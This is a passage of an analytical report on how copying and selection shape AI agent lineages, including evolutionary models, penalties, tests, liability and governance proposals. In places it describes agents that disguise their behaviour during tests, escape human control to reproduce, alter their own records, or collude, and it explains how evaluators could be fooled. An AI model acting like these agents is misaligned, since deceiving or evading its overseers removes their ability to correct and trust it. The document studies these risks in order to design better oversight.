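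None of these rules covers a lineage as such, though the European Commission's Code covers part of one. Its definition of a model includes versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Providers have to consider the versions that together create the risk, and they have to monitor a model until they withdraw it from the market. These duties cover a provider's own versions, but a lineage can continue in other developers' models or in traits that a company carries over to a successor.

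The Code also lets providers compare a new model with an earlier one that serves as a safe reference, and disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. The new model can become a reference for later ones once it has completed the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it, so small changes could accumulate. If each of 50 successive models scored 1 percent higher than the one before, the last would score 64 percent higher than the original reference. The full assessment offers some protection, since it should judge each model's risk as a whole, but also comparing every new model with the original reference would make gradual change easier to see.

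The Code's safety chapter applies to model providers, not to companies that build agents with their models. OpenAI has to consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee, how the software around its model affects the risk. Intercom has no duties under that chapter for building its agent Fin on an OpenAI model, even if it rewrites Fin's prompt hundreds of times and copies only the versions that perform best.

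## Interventions that change which agents succeed

Intercom has little reason to stop rewriting Fin's prompt and copying the versions that perform best, but its clients, insurers and regulators can influence which versions count as best. If agents keep varying and people keep copying them, the remaining way to steer their evolution is to get people to copy helpful agents more than harmful ones.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model to find out when this would work. Each AI instance in the model either spends some of its resources on helping people or spends everything on making more copies. Lo and Zhao call these aligned and self-directed behaviour, whatever the system's goals are. Instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, and they inherit the same probability of helping.

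### Helping people as insurance

In ordinary times, an aligned instance leaves fewer copies than a self-directed one. Its help may make people richer and better able to support AI, but lineages that contributed nothing benefit too. Helpfulness will spread only if people give something extra to the lineages that help.

In the model, people choose which agents to restore after failures. Instances that share weights or infrastructure can all fail at once, for example because of a hardware shortage or a coordinated shutdown. If people mainly restore the instances that helped them, an instance that helps is more likely to return after such a failure.

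Suppose a fraction f of a lineage's instances help, and helping uses up a fraction c of an instance's resources. In a normal generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment, the lineage grows in proportion to 1 − cf. In a fraction p of generations, a shared failure strikes. If people restore every instance that helped and no others, the lineage shrinks in proportion to f. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the lineage that does best in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth:

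p × log(f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − cf)

This is greatest when f = p/c.

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures strike in 5 percent of generations and helping uses 10 percent of an instance's resources, so a lineage does best by helping half the time. Self-directed instances leave two copies in a normal generation, and restored instances leave one after a failure. A lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure. After 100 generations with five failures, a lineage that helps half the time is about 5 times as large as one that always helps, and 62 times as large as one that helps a tenth of the time.

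People will sometimes restore the wrong instances, and some lineages can partly restore themselves. With both included, the share that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. Here s is people's accuracy: they restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The ratio h_A/h_H compares the lineage's capacity to restore itself with people's capacity to restore it. With 90 percent accuracy and a ratio of 0.2, the best share in the example falls from 0.50 to 0.14.

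Two thresholds follow. Even if a lineage can't restore itself at all, selection favours some helping only if people's accuracy exceeds

((1 − p)c + p) / ((1 − p)c + 2p)

And even if people are perfectly accurate, selection favours some helping only if h_A/h_H is below

p / ((1 − p)c)

The next table applies these formulas when helping uses 10 percent of an instance's resources.

| Chance of a shared failure per generation | Largest share of helping that selection favours | Minimum accuracy | Maximum self-restoration, relative to people's capacity |
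|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 0.53 |
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 10% | 92% | 0.10 |

This insurance is worth less when shared failures are rarer. Lo and Zhao have no data on how often such failures happen, so nobody knows which row is most realistic.

AI lineages could also cross the self-restoration threshold by investing in their own recovery. In another example, where people are 95 percent accurate, selection switches abruptly from favoring helpfulness to favoring self-restoration once a unit of resources yields more than nine units of restoration capacity. Population growth can have a similar effect without new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, a larger AI population gets less help per instance, so its own restoration capacity matters more.

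Rewards in ordinary times are a more dependable incentive. If people give a bonus worth a fraction B of an instance's normal yield, with the same accuracy s, selection favours helping all the time when

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

At 90 percent accuracy, a bonus of 12.5 percent would offset the 10 percent that agents lose by helping. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of assumptions and checked how often selection favoured enough helping to keep the human population from shrinking. It did so in 2.4 percent of combinations without a bonus and in 36.4 percent with a 20 percent bonus. The difference shows how much the bonus matters within the model, but these percentages aren't probabilities of survival, because the ranges were only illustrative.

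### Why people may neglect the checking

Rewarding the agents that help requires checking which ones do, and everyone shares the benefit of that checking. Suppose each of 1,000 companies could spend $1,000 a year checking its agents, and each company's checking improved the agents on the market by an amount worth $5 to every company. If all of them checked, each would come out $4,000 ahead. But any one company could save $1,000 by stopping and would lose only $5.

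Economists call this a public good. In Lo and Zhao's model, people inherit a tendency to check or not to check. If everyone benefits equally from the checking, the people who check leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear. Human evolution is far too slow to matter much to AI, but companies that skipped the checking would see higher profits within a year.

Checking can survive if the people who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only once enough people already check. In the 2 percent row of the table, if the people who check are right 95 percent of the time and everyone else restores agents at random, more than 79 percent of people would have to check before selection favoured any helping.

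People may also reward the wrong trait. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after protests from its users, many of whom were attached to the model, but attachment is a poor measure of how much the model helped them.

### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

People who control deployment can also penalise agents they judge to be self-directed, for example by giving them less computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four inherited strategies. A self-directed agent accepts the risk of a penalty, and a compliant agent helps people. A display agent is self-directed but pays to look aligned, and an escape agent pays to reproduce where people can't control it. Relative to an unpenalised self-directed agent, they leave these numbers of copies:

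- Self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π
- Compliant: (1 − c)(1 − επ)
- Display: 1 − c_D
- Escape: 1 − c_E

A penalised agent loses a fraction π of its copies, and evaluators misjudge a self-directed or compliant agent with probability ε. The costs of helping, displaying and escaping are c, c_D and c_E. In Lo and Zhao's example, these costs are 10, 15 and 20 percent, and ε is 10 percent.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Selection favours |
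|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is within these limits:

c/(1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c)/(ε(1 − c))

In the example, the penalty must be between 12.3 and 55.6 percent. A weaker penalty doesn't make up for what agents lose by helping. A stronger one hurts compliant agents too much, because evaluators sometimes penalise them by mistake, while display and escape agents always avoid the penalty.

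This range of penalties depends on how often the evaluators are wrong and how much agents lose by displaying. If the evaluators were wrong 5 percent of the time instead of 10, the upper limit would exceed 100 percent, so no penalty would be too strong. If agents lost only 11 percent by displaying, the upper limit would fall below the lower one, and no penalty would work.

The danger of strong penalties also depends on the assumption that display agents always fool the evaluators. If evaluators caught 5 percent of display agents and penalised them like the rest, compliance in the example would win at any penalty above 12.3 percent. As in the earlier model of repeated testing, a test that catches only a few disguised agents can be very valuable.

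### When control ends

Once people lose control over reproduction, their penalties no longer matter, and selection favours whichever agents leave the most copies under the new conditions. Lo and Zhao calculate how quickly alignment could erode if people then restored agents at random and gave no bonuses. If helping reduces an agent's reproduction by 5 percent per generation, the ratio of always-aligned to self-directed agents falls to about 8 percent of its starting value after 50 generations, or about 25 to 30 years if each generation takes roughly six months.

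Alignment can also erode slowly enough to be hard to notice. In three simulated cases, penalties and bonuses ended, but people still favoured aligned agents when restoring them after failures. The average share of aligned behaviour was at least 87 percent during the first human generation after control ended, but it was falling towards 48, 38 and 20 percent and took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to those levels. An observer could easily conclude after 25 years that the alignment was permanent.

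The insurance result requires instances in a lineage to decide independently whether to help. If they all act alike, a lineage can't hedge by having some instances help and others not, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the first example, the most self-restoration compatible with alignment then falls from 0.53 to 0.16 of people's capacity. Copies of one model often respond alike, so the lower figure may be more realistic. The mathematical model also excludes agents that plan around the rules or influence the people who evaluate them. Such agents could weaken the incentives before control ended.

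### Varied tests and verified outcomes

The easiest improvement may be to make it harder for agents to disguise their behaviour during tests. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during US emissions tests, so the cars passed but polluted more on the road. A fixed, announced test gives the same advantage to any agent that can recognise it.

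Suppose a disguised agent recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well only in those. If the tests differ enough that it recognises each one independently, 20 tests have an 88 percent chance of catching it. If all 20 share the feature by which it recognises tests, the chance may be no better than the 10 percent for a single test. Testers should therefore vary the format, timing and subject, and hide some tests among real work.

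Such tests favour agents that behave the same way whether or not anyone is checking. They could also favour agents that are better at spotting tests, or timid ones that refuse any unusual request in case it is a test. Testers can look for timidity by including strange but harmless requests. Agents that are better at spotting tests are harder to find, because when they spot a test they act just like agents that always behave well.

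Buyers could also pay only after confirming a result, for example that a customer's problem has stayed fixed for a month. This favours agents that do the work over agents that make a good impression. But it may also favour agents that choose easy cases or create problems to solve. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then began pushing children in. A contract that pays per solved problem should therefore also track how many problems arise.

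Harris would replace human judgement with objective criteria, but these favour agents that score well on them, possibly by neglecting whatever the criteria leave out, as agents in the token market neglected accuracy. Harris also suggests capping fitness. Without a cap, a new program can be so successful that its descendants swamp all earlier ones, even if a large share of those descendants are useless. A company could similarly limit the share of work it gives any new version in that version's first month. This would favour versions that stay reliable, but reduce the reward for a version that is much better.

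### Liability and insurance

A company that isn't held responsible for harm has no financial reason to avoid agents that cause it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal ways to hold developers responsible. Courts could treat a dangerous agent as a defective product, or make its developer give up profits earned unjustly at others' expense.

Liability works only if victims can trace the harm. Suppose an agent saves its company $1 per task by skipping a check, and one task in 100 then causes $500 of damage. The expected damage is $5 per task, which is more than the shortcut saves. But if fewer than a fifth of the victims discover what happened and win compensation, the company pays an average of less than $1 per task, and the careless agent is still more profitable.

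Courts could raise damages to make up for harm that goes undiscovered, but this would also increase the reward for hiding it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies conceal the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and argues for mandatory disclosure. Agents may also try to alter their own records, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). Liability therefore favours both careful agents and agents that leave little evidence of harm. Logs that neither the agent nor its company can edit would reduce the advantage of hiding evidence.

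*Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a company post a bond and lose money from it when somebody verifies that its agent has caused harm. The company's losses would be capped at the bond while the agent stayed within its authorised limits, but unlimited if the agent exceeded them. This favours agents that respect their limits, but it does little to prevent rare disasters within those limits. If an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 million a year, but with a $1 million bond the company's expected loss is only $1,000 a year.

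Insurance can cover larger losses, but *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that insurance alone creates moral hazard, because an insured company has less reason to be careful. It proposes tying liability to checks that the agent operates under real constraints. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) studies how insurers could base their prices on an agent's observed behaviour. Companies would then prefer agents with safe-looking records, so the insurer's measurements would become another test that agents could pass without being safe.

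Legal penalties might also influence agents' behavior without selection. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that capable agents respond to the threat of liability or asset seizure if it affects their goals, even if nobody trained them to. But an agent that obeys the law to avoid a penalty may break it when the penalty is unlikely, like the agent in Hendrycks's example that tries only to avoid getting caught.

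### Purchasing rules

Large buyers can act before any harm occurs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* notes that contracts for AI systems already include promises by the seller to cover certain losses. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* suggests that insurance could become a condition of purchase. A government or hospital group could also require unannounced tests, logs that can't be edited, and a record of which earlier versions an agent came from.

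Large buyers also have a stronger reason to pay for checking. In the example of 1,000 companies, each $1,000 check was worth $5 to every company. If 300 of the companies bought their agents together, each check would be worth $1,500 to the group, so it would be worthwhile for them to cover the full cost themselves.

Purchasing rules favour agents that meet the buyer's requirements and developers that document their work. The rules could also favour large developers that can afford the paperwork, and agents tuned to one buyer's checklist. If many buyers adopt the same checklist, they will all miss the same faults.

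### Hendrycks's remedies

Several of Hendrycks's proposals would build restraint into agents or the relations between them. The table lists what each proposal might select for. The warnings about self-deception and collusion come from Hendrycks, and the other entries in the last column are inferences from how the proposals would work.

| Proposal | How it works | Trait it would favour | Trait that might come with it |
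|---|---|---|---|
| Moral parliament | The agent simulates delegates for different moral theories, who bargain and vote on what it should do | Avoiding extreme actions | Describing choices in ways that win the vote |
| Artificial conscience | A separate module blocks actions it judges immoral | Restraint when nobody is watching | Harm in forms the module doesn't recognise |
| Honesty constraint | Developers check an agent's statements against its internal beliefs | Saying what it believes | Self-deception, or believing what is convenient |
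| Automated inspection | Other AI systems search the agent's network for dangerous functions | Having no dangerous functions that inspectors can find | Dangerous functions in an unfamiliar form |
| AI Leviathan | Cooperating agents band together to stop any agent that exploits others | Cooperation within the group | Collusion against people |

Hendrycks considers none of these sufficient and recommends several with different weaknesses. The Leviathan, named after Hobbes's term for a state strong enough to keep the peace, also fails if one agent is more powerful than all the others combined.

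Hendrycks also suggests making AI systems depend on people to spread, somewhat as algae depend on the coral that shelters them, but expects the systems to evolve ways around this eventually. Lo and Zhao's results imply that dependence favours helpful agents only if people support those agents more than others. If people supported all agents equally, even agents that depended on them completely would gain nothing by helping.

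Hendrycks models AI regulation on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs before airlines can use them. Deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in 20 years. Aviation rules have mostly followed accidents, but Hendrycks wants AI rules in place before accidents happen. Requiring advance approval for AI would favour designs that regulators understand, but also designs that do well in the approval tests and worse elsewhere.

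Hendrycks would also avoid giving AI systems rights for several decades, so that people can still influence which ones survive. This would keep the other remedies available, but it would harm any AI systems that turned out to have interests of their own.

### Public rules with automatic penalties

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of agents from outside, regardless of each agent's internal workings. A public document lists the forbidden actions and the penalty for each. One program, the Oracle, checks the agents' logs and messages for violations, and another, the Controller, imposes the penalties. In one version, an agent moves from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and can return to active status through good behaviour.

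If every violation is detected, the penalty has to exceed the most an agent could gain by breaking the rule. If the Oracle detects only a quarter of violations, the penalty has to be more than four times that gain. Lo and Zhao's upper limit may apply if the Oracle also flags agents that obeyed the rules, because large penalties will then fall on some of them.

In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the system in a simulated market. Two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, and could collude by dividing the products between them. The researchers ran the simulation 90 times under each set of rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without governance and in 5.6 percent with the Oracle and Controller. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it.

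This is good evidence that enforced penalties can work where a written rule doesn't, at least in a market where the signs of collusion are public. But nobody copied the successful agents, so the experiment tested how agents respond to penalties, not which ones selection would favour. If companies copied the agents with the highest profits after fines, they would favour agents that obey the published rules, but they might also favour agents that collude in ways the Oracle doesn't monitor.

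Pierucci and colleagues also suggest training new models on the recorded behaviour of agents that complied. This would make compliance heritable, but the new models could also inherit any undetected collusion in those records.

Copying creates a further loophole if penalties apply to a single instance, because a company can shut down a suspended agent and start an identical one with a clean record. A variant that breaks the rules could keep spreading through new copies, however harshly the Controller penalized each one. Penalties would affect which variants succeed only if the record of violations carried over to new agents in the same lineage.
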